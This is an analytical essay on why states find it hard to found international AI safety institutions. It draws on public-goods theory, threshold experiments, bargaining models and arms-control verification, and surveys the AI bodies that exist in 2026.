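# Collective-action obstacles to founding international AI safety institutions

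## What an international AI safety institution is, and which ones exist

An international AI safety institution is a standing body with members from several countries whose task is to assess, set rules for, check or reduce serious risks from advanced AI. Advanced AI here means highly capable, general-purpose models of the kind that a small number of companies ("labs") build. The risks include misuse (such as a criminal group using a model to write malware or design a toxin), accidents, and models that act against the intentions of the people running them. Many of these risks cross borders, and since about 2023 governments, international organisations and some labs have called for international bodies to deal with them.

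Few such bodies exist, and none has much power. This is partly because experts still disagree about how large the dangers are and how to measure them. There is also a political problem much older than AI, which states have faced over the climate, disarmament and epidemics. Even if a body would be worth more to its members than it costs them, it may never be founded, because each state would rather that others paid for it.

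### Four tasks

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses four, one of which would mainly spread access to AI among countries that cannot build it and is only loosely related to safety. Setting that model aside, and separating writing rules from checking compliance, leaves four safety tasks: assessing the science, setting standards, verifying compliance, and doing joint safety research. Each has a well-known precedent outside AI, and they differ greatly in what they require of members.

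Scientific assessment is the function that requires the least of member states. The usual model is the IPCC, the UN-backed panel that reports on what climate scientists know. Governments nominate the experts, who review the research. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 states wrote its recent assessment, drawing on some 14,000 papers. Government representatives and scientists go through the key documents line by line and approve them by consensus. A member state therefore gives up some of its officials' time and some freedom to dispute the findings afterwards, but it need not change any policy, since the panel avoids recommending one. For AI, the harder part may be the science. *International AI Institutions* relays two objections. The IPCC could build on almost two decades of earlier multilateral assessments, which AI lacks, and researchers who study digital technology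 often cannot get the data they need.

A standard, by contrast, has no effect until members write it into their own law and enforce it. States have a strong reason to do this with the standards of ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, because other states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could treat AI the same way and refuse imports from countries that no international body has certified. Their main worry is that international standard-setting is slow, while frontier models go out of date within a year.

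The third task is verification, which means checking whether a party keeps to an agreement. Its strictness varies. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, states report on themselves. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, check whether governments have adopted their rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, goes furthest by sending inspectors to nuclear sites. The AI counterpart would be a body that finds and inspects large data centres.

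To accept inspections, a member has to let foreigners into places it would prefer to keep secret and believe that its rivals are not cheating somewhere the inspectors never look. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and the history of arms control supports this. Negotiators secured verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention after difficult talks, but failed to secure it for the Biological Weapons Convention.

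Joint research takes money and people but requires members to follow few rules. The model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. A CERN for AI safety would need large amounts of computing power and the best researchers. Unlike a physics laboratory, it would also need access to the AI models that private labs guard, which only those labs can grant. Ho and colleagues list this access as one of the two chief problems for such a project. The other is that it might draw safety researchers away from the labs, where they may do more good.

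### Public goods and free riding

Ten households share an unlit private lane. Every €100 that one of them spends on street lamps provides light worth €30 to each of the ten. If all ten contribute €100, each gets €300 worth of light, a net gain of €200. A household that contributes nothing while the other nine pay gains €270. However many neighbours contribute, a household loses €70 by paying, because it gives up €100 and gets back €30 worth of light. If all ten decide not to pay for this reason, the lane stays dark and each is €200 worse off than if everyone had contributed.

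Light on a lane is a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one party's enjoyment does not use it up. The household that kept its money was free riding, because it enjoyed a public good and left the cost to others. The situation is a collective-action problem, in which each party's own incentives lead the group to a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. This can happen even if nobody on the lane is stupid or malicious and everyone sincerely wants the lamps.

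In one respect, the safety of advanced AI is clearly a public good. If a lab in one country makes sure that its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, people in every other country are a little safer, whether or not their governments contributed, and one country's safety does not use up another's. Ho and colleagues point out that national regulation may fail to protect a state even within its own territory, because people can use AI products from abroad and because accidents and misuse have effects across borders. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a lab will tend to do too little about safety because it pays the full cost of its safety measures and captures only part of the benefit, and that a government deciding how much to spend on safety has the same incentive.

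The comparison fails in other respects. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the good itself, a world in which AI systems are safe, from the means of achieving it, and many of the means are not public goods. Computing power, research money and skilled people are private goods, because whoever has them can keep others from using them, and what one project uses is unavailable to others. Any number of labs could use a safety technique at once, but the lab that invented it can keep it secret, at least for a time.

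Secrecy is tempting because safety work and capability work overlap. Methods that make a model more controllable often make it more useful too, so a state that fears falling behind may not want to share them with a rival, even if sharing would make everyone safer. The overlap also means that a lab will fund some safety work out of self-interest, without pressure from an institution, because a model that reliably does what customers ask is a better product. The free-riding argument therefore applies fully only to measures that disadvantage the lab or state taking them and mostly help outsiders, such as delaying a profitable release, publishing a method that competitors can copy, or opening a data centre to inspectors.

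States differ widely in their capacity to develop advanced AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most countries use advanced AI without making any. They bear some of the risk but have no frontier lab to restrain, so they can contribute to safety only through money, expertise or political pressure. For this reason, Blomquist and colleagues warn that talk of a global good must not dilute the responsibility of the few states and labs that could do the most for safety.

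### What exists in December 2026

Many international AI initiatives have little to do with safety in this sense. Pax Silica, an American-led group with 24 signatories, focuses on supply chains for chips and minerals. The AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and technology executives, prioritizes the 2.2 billion people who are offline.

Six bodies or processes come closer to being international AI safety institutions. Two accompanied the international AI summits that began in 2023: a network of the government institutes that test advanced models, and a recurring scientific report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes both. Two more belong to the UN. The fifth is the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding China led. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*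 (Xinhua, 2026) sets out its aims, and its founding agreement is a treaty, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The newest is a dialogue between the American and Chinese governments, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both sides' announcements of it.

| Body | Date | Members | Task | Binding force | Source |
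|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 2024 | As of September 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US and the EU | Testing advanced models; nearest to joint research | None | Belfield |
| International AI Safety Report | From 2024 | Experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Assessing the science | None | Belfield |
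| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | First report July 2026 | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Assessing the science | None; makes no policy recommendations | Tanner and colleagues |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First session July 2026 | All 193 UN member states | Discussion, which may prepare the way for standards | None | Tanner and colleagues |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signed July 2026 | 29 signatory states, none of them Western | Promoting cooperation and global governance of AI | A treaty, with few clear commitments | Xinhua; Stan; Tanner and colleagues |
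| US-China AI dialogue | Announced September 2026 | China and the US | Exchanging views; a channel for reporting incidents | None announced | ChinaTechNews |

Almost none of these is a full standing body. The International AI Safety Report is a publication. The UN panel has a three-year remit, and the Global Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among experts, some of whom thought the one organisation with a founding treaty seemed "more of an optics exercise".

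Assessment is fairly well covered by two expert groups, and the same scientist leads one and co-chairs the other. The network of institutes is a start on joint research. Standards are less developed. Technical organisations such as ISO have done some early work, and European standards bodies approved a first standard in support of the EU's AI Act in 2026, but nothing in the table resembles ICAO, whose rules states adopt because being left out would harm them.

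No body in the table has a mandate to verify that a state or a lab keeps to an agreement, and for the most part there is no agreement to verify. The institutes do test models, but they do so with the owner's permission, which is different from verifying compliance. In the United States, home to most of the leading labs, the government's testing centre works through agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tanner and colleagues note that the executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaims any power to license or block a model. Labs can therefore withdraw this access, and an international inspector would start from a weaker position than the US government.

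Belfield argues that AI can be inspected even though it is software, because training the largest models takes enormous, visible data centres full of chips. Many steps in the supply chain for those chips have only one to three companies in the world, whereas the goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. On this view AI is, if anything, easier to track than nuclear material. The argument depends on the most capable models continuing to need that much hardware, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would undercut it. Ho and colleagues think adequate monitoring across the major geopolitical divides would be very hard to achieve, though they add that the great powers may have a shared interest in safety. Together, the two works suggest that the harder part of verification is getting states to accept inspectors, rather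 than finding something to inspect.

States would also have to be willing to bear two kinds of cost for an institution. The founding cost arises once, before the institution can work, and covers negotiation, political capital, concessions to reluctant parties, ratification, premises and staff. The running cost recurs every year and includes what members lose by complying. The founders, meaning the states and labs that bear the founding cost, may not bear most of the running cost.

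The parties also want different things for their money. Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building up their own AI capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first. The benefits of safety would go largely to people outside the founding countries, many of them not yet born. This raises the question of who would pay to found such an institution and who would pay to keep it running.

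## Why founding an institution is itself a collective-action problem

Ten households that want street lamps could set up a residents' association to collect dues and buy the lamps. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that in a large group, nobody would set up the association. Its members benefit from it whether or not they helped create it, so anyone who would rather not pay for the lamps has the same reason not to pay for the association.

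Olson illustrates the problem with an industry of many small firms. They all want a higher price, which they could get if they all produced less. But a firm that cuts its own output loses sales and barely moves the price, so every firm keeps producing and the price falls. The firms might then ask the government for a tariff, but lobbying for one takes staff, advertising and money. A firm that pays for the lobby bears the full cost of its contribution and gets a small share of the gain, just as it would if it cut output. Olson thinks this holds even if every firm in the industry is convinced that the tariff would help it.

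### The second-order problem

Applied to AI safety, the argument is that states and labs do too little about safety because much of the benefit goes to others. An institution could correct this by setting rules and checking that members follow them. But a state that did not help found the institution would also enjoy the safer world, so the institution is itself a public good, and states have the same incentive to skimp on it as they do on safety. This is a second-order collective-action problem, meaning one that arises in creating the institution that should solve the first.

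Within a country, the usual solution is taxation. Olson points out that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, despite patriotism, shared culture and the obvious value of law and order. International bodies cannot tax anyone. Even within a country, taxation leaves an earlier problem unsolved, because somebody had to found the state that collects the taxes. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes justified the state by arguing that people could not have domestic peace without it. *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’* opens a book that critiques this justification by studying how people cooperate without coercion. Hobbes's justification faces a dilemma, because if people cannot cooperate without a state, it is hard to see how they could have agreed to create one, and if they can, it is less clear why they need one.

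Olson argues in the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) that law and order was mostly set up by conquerors, because an orderly country yields more tax, rather than by agreement. Nobody proposes to found an AI safety institution by conquest, so its founders will have to act voluntarily.

The public-good premise holds better for some institutions than for others. Olson observes that the same thing can be a public good to one group and a private good to another. A parade, for example, is a public good to people who watch from the windows of tall buildings and a private good to those who buy seats in the stands. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe benefits members and non-members alike, but members could open their markets only to one another's AI products. The second-order argument is weaker for institutions that can reserve more of their value for members.

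A more serious doubt is whether the *same* incentive operates at both levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes collective action in general as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The street lamps fit this description, because each household does better by not paying, whatever its neighbours do, and so the lane stays dark although everyone wants it lit. Each €100 buys a little more light no matter how many neighbours have paid. Founding an institution may be different, since a partly founded institution is often useless.

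### Ten states and a bill of 60

Suppose that ten equal states would each gain 10 from a body that costs 60 to found. Together they would gain 100, so the body is well worth founding. If the others pay nothing, no state will pay 60 alone to gain 10, and the body is not founded. If each state pays 6, each comes out 4 ahead. Every state is then pivotal, meaning that the body fails without its contribution, because the other nine raise only 54. A state that withdrew would save 6 but lose 10, so none gains by withdrawing.

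Both outcomes are stable because no state can do better by changing its own decision alone. The situation differs from a prisoner's dilemma in that a state that expects the other nine to pay will want to pay as well, so the body can be founded without any state acting against its own interest. The difficulty is partly assurance, since each state needs good reason to expect the others to pay, and partly selection, since the states must settle on the same outcome out of several. Besides equal shares, any other division of the 60 in which no state pays more than 10 is also stable.

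*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes the same structure in climate policy. If avoiding catastrophic warming requires emissions cuts by a few large emitters, such as China and the United States, each has a selfish reason to cut once it is confident that enough others will.

Confidence of this kind is harder to come by than it sounds. Assume that a state which pays its 6 cannot get it back if the body fails. Paying then makes sense only if the chance that all nine others pay is above 60%. If the nine decide independently, each of them must be about 94.5% likely to pay. With partners who are 90% reliable, the chance that all nine pay is only about 39%, and a cautious government keeps its money, even though it wants the body and every other government wants it too. (Pledges that bind only if enough others join would remove this risk.)

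Free riding returns as soon as there are more willing states than the body needs. Let twelve states stand to gain 10 each, with the cost still at 60 and the contribution still at 6, so that ten payers are enough. One state's net gain then depends on how many of the other eleven pay:

| Others who pay | Net gain if it pays | Net gain if it does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than nine | −6 | 0 |
| Exactly nine | 4 | 0 |
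| Ten or eleven | 4 | 10 |

Paying is worthwhile only if exactly nine others pay. If the state assumes that the others decide independently and are equally likely to pay, the chance of exactly nine paying peaks at about 30%, when each is 82% likely to pay. Even then, the state would spend 6 for an expected return of about 3. Ten particular states could still found the body if everyone knew which ten they were, because each would again be pivotal. But every state would rather be one of the two that gain 10 without paying, and nothing in the situation determines which two those are.

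The example also assumes that the body cannot shrink. Suppose instead that the founders would go ahead with 54 by hiring fewer staff, and that each state's benefit would fall in proportion, from 10 to 9. A state that withdrew would then save 6 and lose 1, so the ten states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the costs and benefits of the full-sized body are the same as before. Diplomats are often willing to accept a weaker body rather than none, and when states know this, each has a reason to hold back its contribution.

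Olson argued that a rational person will not contribute to a large organisation just to prevent it from failing, because nobody notices the loss of one dues payer and so no member can believe that the organisation's survival depends on them. This argument holds for a million consumers, and perhaps for many of the UN's 193 members when the contribution is money, but not for ten states that each supply a tenth of the cost. Olson himself exempted small groups from the strict form of his conclusion.

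The argument so far assumes that the states want the same thing. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) distinguishes coordination problems, such as developing a common AI platform, from races in which one developer gains by acting against the general interest. A state that expects to win such a race may prefer that no institution exist, and better assurances about the other nine states will not change that preference.

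### Total effort, weakest participant and best effort

Whether a missing contribution destroys a public good or merely reduces it depends on how contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that they add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount available to everyone may instead equal the smallest individual contribution, or the largest. If three states contribute 5, 5 and 2, the result is 12 when contributions add up, 2 when the smallest sets the amount, and 5 when the largest does. Raising the 2 to a 3 increases the total to 13 and the minimum to 3 but leaves the maximum at 5.

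Each rule creates a different problem. When total effort counts, every party is tempted to leave the last units to others. When a good depends on the weakest participant, states have little room to free ride, because a state that does less than everyone else also lowers its own protection. But no state gains by doing more than the least it expects from any other, so low expectations of one participant reduce everyone's effort. With a best-effort good, one contributor is enough and the rest can free ride, provided that somebody volunteers.

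Of the four tasks of an AI safety institution, scientific assessment comes closest to depending on a single best effort, because one sound report can serve every government and a second adds much less. This may help explain why assessment is further along than the other tasks, though it is also the cheapest. A single effort may still not be enough, because governments have to believe the report, and they are more likely to believe one that their own experts helped write.

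Joint research also belongs mainly in this category. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of a fundamental advance in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified), which others could adopt once someone found it. They conclude that resources should go to a few key technical problems. A single rich state or lab could fund such work alone, but it could also keep the results to itself.

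One good draft is enough to create a standard, but its benefit depends on how many states adopt it. Blomquist and colleagues treat shared standards for safety assessment as a total-effort problem. They compare them to controls on the aerosol chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which required both producing and consuming countries to take part. They add that AI developers might move to places with lighter rules. If one relocated lab could cause a catastrophe by itself, everyone's safety would depend on the laxest jurisdiction with enough computing power rather than on total effort.

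Verification is the clearest case of a task that depends on the weakest participant. Inspectors who have seen every large data centre in nine states cannot rule out a dangerous project in the tenth. The tenth state is therefore pivotal and cannot rely on others to do the job. For the largest models, few states are pivotal as long as most of the necessary computing power remains in the United States and China.

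### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

If this reasoning is right, people should contribute when they know the outcome depends on them, and stop when they don't know this. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten.

Each player could buy up to twenty poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost money. The players could not make binding agreements, but before buying chips, each proposed a target for the group and announced a personal pledge. Some groups knew the threshold was 150. Others knew only that a spinning wheel would pick a number between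 100 and 200 after they had made their choices. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the loss was exactly €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20.

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and each of the two failures came from a single player who gave far less than promised. All ten groups that were uncertain about the size of the loss still reached the threshold of 150 chips. But all 20 groups that did not know the threshold suffered the loss. They bought about 77 to 80 chips on average, roughly half as many as the other groups, which made the loss certain for 16 of them and at least 80% likely for the other four.

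When the threshold is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who also buys 15 spends €6 and avoids losing €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range raises the chance of reaching it by only one percentage point. That improvement is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the €0.05 that every chip pays each player, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore puts the players back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the losses at stake are the same.

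In the groups that knew the threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Groups that did not know it proposed higher targets but fell short of them, and at least three quarters of their players gave less than they had promised. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they chose their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used the same game to calculate how much uncertainty it takes to cause this. If the possible thresholds span a range of *W* chips, one more chip costs €1 and is worth 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, so buying it is in the player's own interest only if *W* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. They then ran the game with several ranges, all centred on 150. With a range of 145 to 155, which is below this limit, four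 of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, just above the limit, none of the ten groups avoided it.

Exactly where this line falls depends on the prices in the game, and the collapse does not always happen. In a similar game without practice rounds, players mostly kept their pledges, and uncertainty about the threshold did no clear harm. Students who play once for a few euros are also a poor model of governments that deal with one another for decades.

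A more recent experiment let players learn from one another over time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds they paid into a common account, and they lost 90% of their remaining money if the total fell short of a threshold. The threshold was $120 for some groups and a random amount between $0 and $240 for others. Halfway through, some of the groups with an unknown threshold received an unexpected warning that narrowed that range.

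| What the group knew | Groups that raised at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–156 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–132 | 70% |

Only the narrower warning clearly raised contributions. Even then, the difference between 70% and 30% was not statistically significant with ten groups in each condition. Only two of the ten groups raised the $132, or $22 per member, that would have guaranteed their safety.

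The situation with AI is worse than in any of these games. Nobody knows how capable a model must be, or how far safety work must lag behind, before a catastrophe becomes likely. There may be no sharp threshold at all, and there is no agreed range with known odds. *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* reports that uncertainty did the most damage when players did not even know the probabilities. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies this research to AI and argues that careful safety policies remain fragile while labs and governments disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how the others would respond. Mengesha also writes that cooperation collapses when the consequences of crossing the threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg found the opposite.

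If the laboratory results apply to states, then states could disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be and still cooperate, as long as they roughly agreed on what it would take to prevent one. Scientific assessment could help, but only if it greatly narrowed the range of estimates of what prevention would take, so a report that moved expert opinion from "very uncertain" to "somewhat uncertain" might change nothing.

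The uncertainty also affects founding an institution less than making it adequate. The cost of setting up a body is fairly predictable, and a treaty can create a sharp threshold by stating how many ratifications bring it into force. States are far less certain how many members the body needs, and how intrusive its inspections must be, before anyone is safer. They may therefore manage to found an institution and still leave it too weak. Barrett and Dannenberg see this pattern in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord on climate change, in which governments agreed on a limit of 2°C and then made voluntary pledges that virtually guaranteed missing it.

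### What founders get for themselves

Besides their share of a safer world, founders may get seats on the governing council, the headquarters, jobs for their nationals, prestige and an early say over the rules. An opponent of the second-order argument can point out that states often found organisations, and that these rewards help to explain why.

Olson argued that large groups organise when members receive a separate benefit for contributing or a penalty for not contributing, which he called selective incentives. Farm organisations in the United States gained most of their members through associated cooperatives and insurance companies, and medical associations offer journals, referrals and certification. Seats in an international institution, or the chance to host its headquarters, could give states a similar incentive to help found it.

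The size of these benefits matters, however. Suppose that each state that pays its 6 also gets a private benefit worth 3 if the body is founded. In the ten-state case, the chance of success that justifies paying falls from 60% to 46%, and the required reliability of each partner falls from 94.5% to about 92%. This helps only modestly because a benefit such as a council seat is worth nothing if the body never opens. In the twelve-state case, if enough other states pay, a state that doesn't pay still gains 10, while one that does gains 7. Free riding remains more profitable unless the private benefit is at least 6, the whole contribution, and paying is the better choice only above that level.

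An institution that does not yet exist also has few rewards to offer. Mengesha proposes a registry in which labs, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in specified emergencies. Participants with good plans could get access to public computing power or become eligible for government contracts. A government can offer such rewards because it already owns the computers and signs the contracts. An international body could offer them only if a member supplied them first, and that member would be paying part of the founding cost.

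Private benefits can also lead states to found the wrong institution. Council seats and a headquarters are worth nearly as much in a body that only holds conferences as in one that inspects data centres, and hosting conferences is far less demanding. A state seeking influence can get it from rules that suit its own companies. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may supply safety standards that mainly serve themselves and protect their technological lead. They think the rest of the world could still benefit, but warn that such unilateral moves may intensify the race between the powers. The objection is therefore better at explaining why new AI organisations keep appearing than at showing that states will found one that restrains them.

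Many of these rewards are also scarce. All twelve states can benefit from a safer world at once, but only one can host the headquarters, and a rule that favours one country's labs may handicap another's. Founders can therefore fight over the rewards that attracted them, even when they all want the institution to exist.

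## Bargaining over the terms before the institution exists

In the ten-state example, equal shares of 6 are only one way to raise the 60. Five states could pay 9 each and the other five 3 each. The first five would still gain 1 each, and the others 7. All ten therefore want the body, but each wants to be among those that pay 3. The body isn't founded until they agree on who pays what, even if each of them would pay 9 rather than go without it.

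### What there is to bargain over

The budget is the simplest item. Members also have to agree on the mandate (whether the body only assesses risks or also inspects data centres, for instance), location, votes and access. Reasonable proposals for dividing votes can differ widely. The United States would hold about 0.5% of the votes if each of the UN's 193 members had one, but about 75% if votes followed computing power, based on its share of the largest AI supercomputers. Two kinds of access are in dispute: the access inspectors need to the labs' models, and the access to models and chips that countries without advanced AI want as their reward for joining.

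The parties also want such a body for different purposes, so in the UN's consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's agency for digital technologies. This ranking is a crude measure of priorities. The submission by OECD (2026) reproduces the question, which let respondents choose up to four themes from a list, so a government that chose capacity-building could also choose safety. Very few governments have a frontier lab on their territory, so the result probably reflects the wishes of AI-using countries more than those of the United States or China.

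Different priorities can even help countries reach agreement. Suppose one country gains 8 from inspecting another's data centres, and the other loses 3 by admitting the inspectors. The second country gains 8 from a programme of computing power and training, and the first loses 3 by paying for it. Each item alone leaves one country worse off, but the two together leave each 5 better off. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes roughly this kind of package, pairing a common framework for evaluating frontier models with equitable access.

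Countries may want a lot in return, however. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that the co-chairs of the July meeting saw growing agreement that countries need capacity, "not access alone", so permission to use other people's models is unlikely to satisfy them. Trading chips for cooperation on safety is also awkward, because every country that receives enough chips becomes another place where somebody could train a dangerous model.

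The parties do not agree on where to bargain. According to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, seven countries were parties to all the AI governance initiatives in its sample and 118 were parties to none. Those 118 have good reason to prefer the UN, where they have a seat. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States, which has the most to offer in chips and models, spoke against the UN's Global Dialogue at the Security Council the day before the dialogue's launch in September 2025.

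### Why a longer future can delay agreement

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that nearly every international issue involves two problems in sequence. States first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt. Then they have to enforce it, because each may gain by breaking it. Earlier theorists had tended to treat a given issue as either a bargaining problem or an enforcement problem.

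Fearon models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A state that cheats gains until the other notices, after which both stop cooperating for good. This threat deters cheating if states care enough about later years and can detect violations quickly. A long future therefore helps with enforcement, as the standard view had held.

It has the opposite effect on the bargaining. Suppose two states would gain a combined 10 a year from an AI safety body, and only two sets of terms are available. One gives the first state 6 and the second 4, and the other does the reverse. Each state holds out for the terms that give it 6, and whichever gives in first gets 4.

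Suppose the body would be useful for only the next five years. A state that holds out for the first year loses the 4 it could have had by giving in. If the other side yields during that year, the state gets an extra 2 in each of the remaining four years, or 8 in all. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the other side yielding is above 50%. If the body would be useful for 21 years, the state still loses 4 by waiting a year, but winning brings an extra 2 in each of the remaining 20 years, or 40 in all, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%.

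Both states make the same calculation, so both hold out for longer. In Fearon's main model there is no fixed end date, and states discount the future at a constant yearly rate *r*, which is high if they are impatient or doubt that the agreement will last. If there is a standoff, its average length in years is

*D* / (*r* × *L*)

where *D* is the yearly difference between good terms and bad ones, and *L* is what the two states together lose in each year without an agreement, counting only what each would get on its worse terms. Here *D* is 2 and *L* is 8. The table compares this delay with Fearon's condition for enforcement, assuming that a cheat gains 12 a year until the other side finds out and nothing afterwards.

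| Yearly discount rate | Slowest detection that still deters cheating | Average standoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 2 years | 1.25 years |
| 10% | About 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 5% | About 8 years | 5 years |

Patient states can tolerate slow detection, but they also take longer to agree. The delay need not be long, because one side may give in at once, and neither gains much by holding out if the terms differ little. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and the discount rate is 10%. The states agree within a year about 63% of the time, and this is the slowest case.

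Trade talks fit the pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the decisive concessions only when the American government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. Fearon thinks they fought so hard because they expected the result to bind them. He also makes the more surprising claim that patience itself causes delay, but he supports it only with rough comparisons because a government's patience is hard to measure. States usually agree quickly on short-lived arrangements, such as joint action to steady a currency, while border disputes can last for generations.

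The two states cannot always split the difference and take 5 each. Fearon accepts that they would normally agree at once if they knew each other's position and could offer any division. But governments hide how badly they need a deal, and the one that can best do without it has to prove this by waiting. Some items are also hard to split, because a headquarters goes to one city and a state either has a veto or does not.

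The risk of exclusion is another source of pressure. When Britain held up negotiations on the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to go ahead without it. Founders of an AI standards body could make the same threat to most countries. But founders of a body to inspect the largest data centres could hardly threaten to exclude the United States or China, because the body would have little to inspect without either of them.

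Fearon also expects little serious bargaining over agreements that states think they cannot enforce. States may instead sign something vague, discuss how monitoring might work, or not negotiate at all. AI diplomacy in 2026 looks much like this. The one founding treaty contains few clear commitments, and no states are negotiating an inspectorate. If verification became practical, open disputes over terms could be a sign of progress.

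AI may also make a long future less helpful for enforcing agreements. The threat to stop cooperating deters cheating only if carrying it out would still hurt the cheater. A state that gained a decisive lead by cheating would have little to fear from a rival's retaliation. The political scientist Tingley finds a related effect: a state that expects its bargaining strength to decline has more incentive to choose a wasteful conflict now the more it cares about the future.

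### Inspections that reveal too much

Enforcing an agreement depends on monitoring, and states have to bargain over that too. Opening their territory to inspectors would remove the fear of secret cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states don't simply do this because an inspector who can see whether a state is arming can usually see other things too.

In their model, one state might arm and another wants to be sure it does not. For a deal to hold, inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. Suppose a state would cheat unless the chance of detection were at least 70%. If inspections become dangerously revealing only above a 90% chance of detection, any level between 70% and 90% works. If they become dangerous at 50%,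 no level works, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state would lose nothing by allowing inspections, and the other side would know at once if that state armed.

Their starkest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors needed to search the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

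Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, and spies could see them under construction, so no inspectors were necessary. A factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers, and only intrusive inspections could have shown which it was making. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have shown how poorly armed it was.

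An AI data centre is large and slow to build, like a battleship, but, as with an aircraft factory, it is hard to tell from outside what it is doing, whether training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Inspectors who went in to find out might learn how a lab trains its models or what its government uses them for. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point to a further difficulty, which is that states want to restrain the military uses of such technology without giving up valuable civilian ones.

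Better inspection methods can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on medium-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept them either. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, inspectors used a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

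Researchers working on AI verification in 2025 and 2026 hope to do something similar for computing, by proving one fact about a computation, such as its size, while hiding the rest. Chips might keep records that their owner cannot alter, or cryptography might let an inspector check a claim without seeing the model or the data. If this worked, it would remove much of the reason for refusing inspection. Both sides would still have to trust the equipment, and these methods would not detect undeclared data centres.

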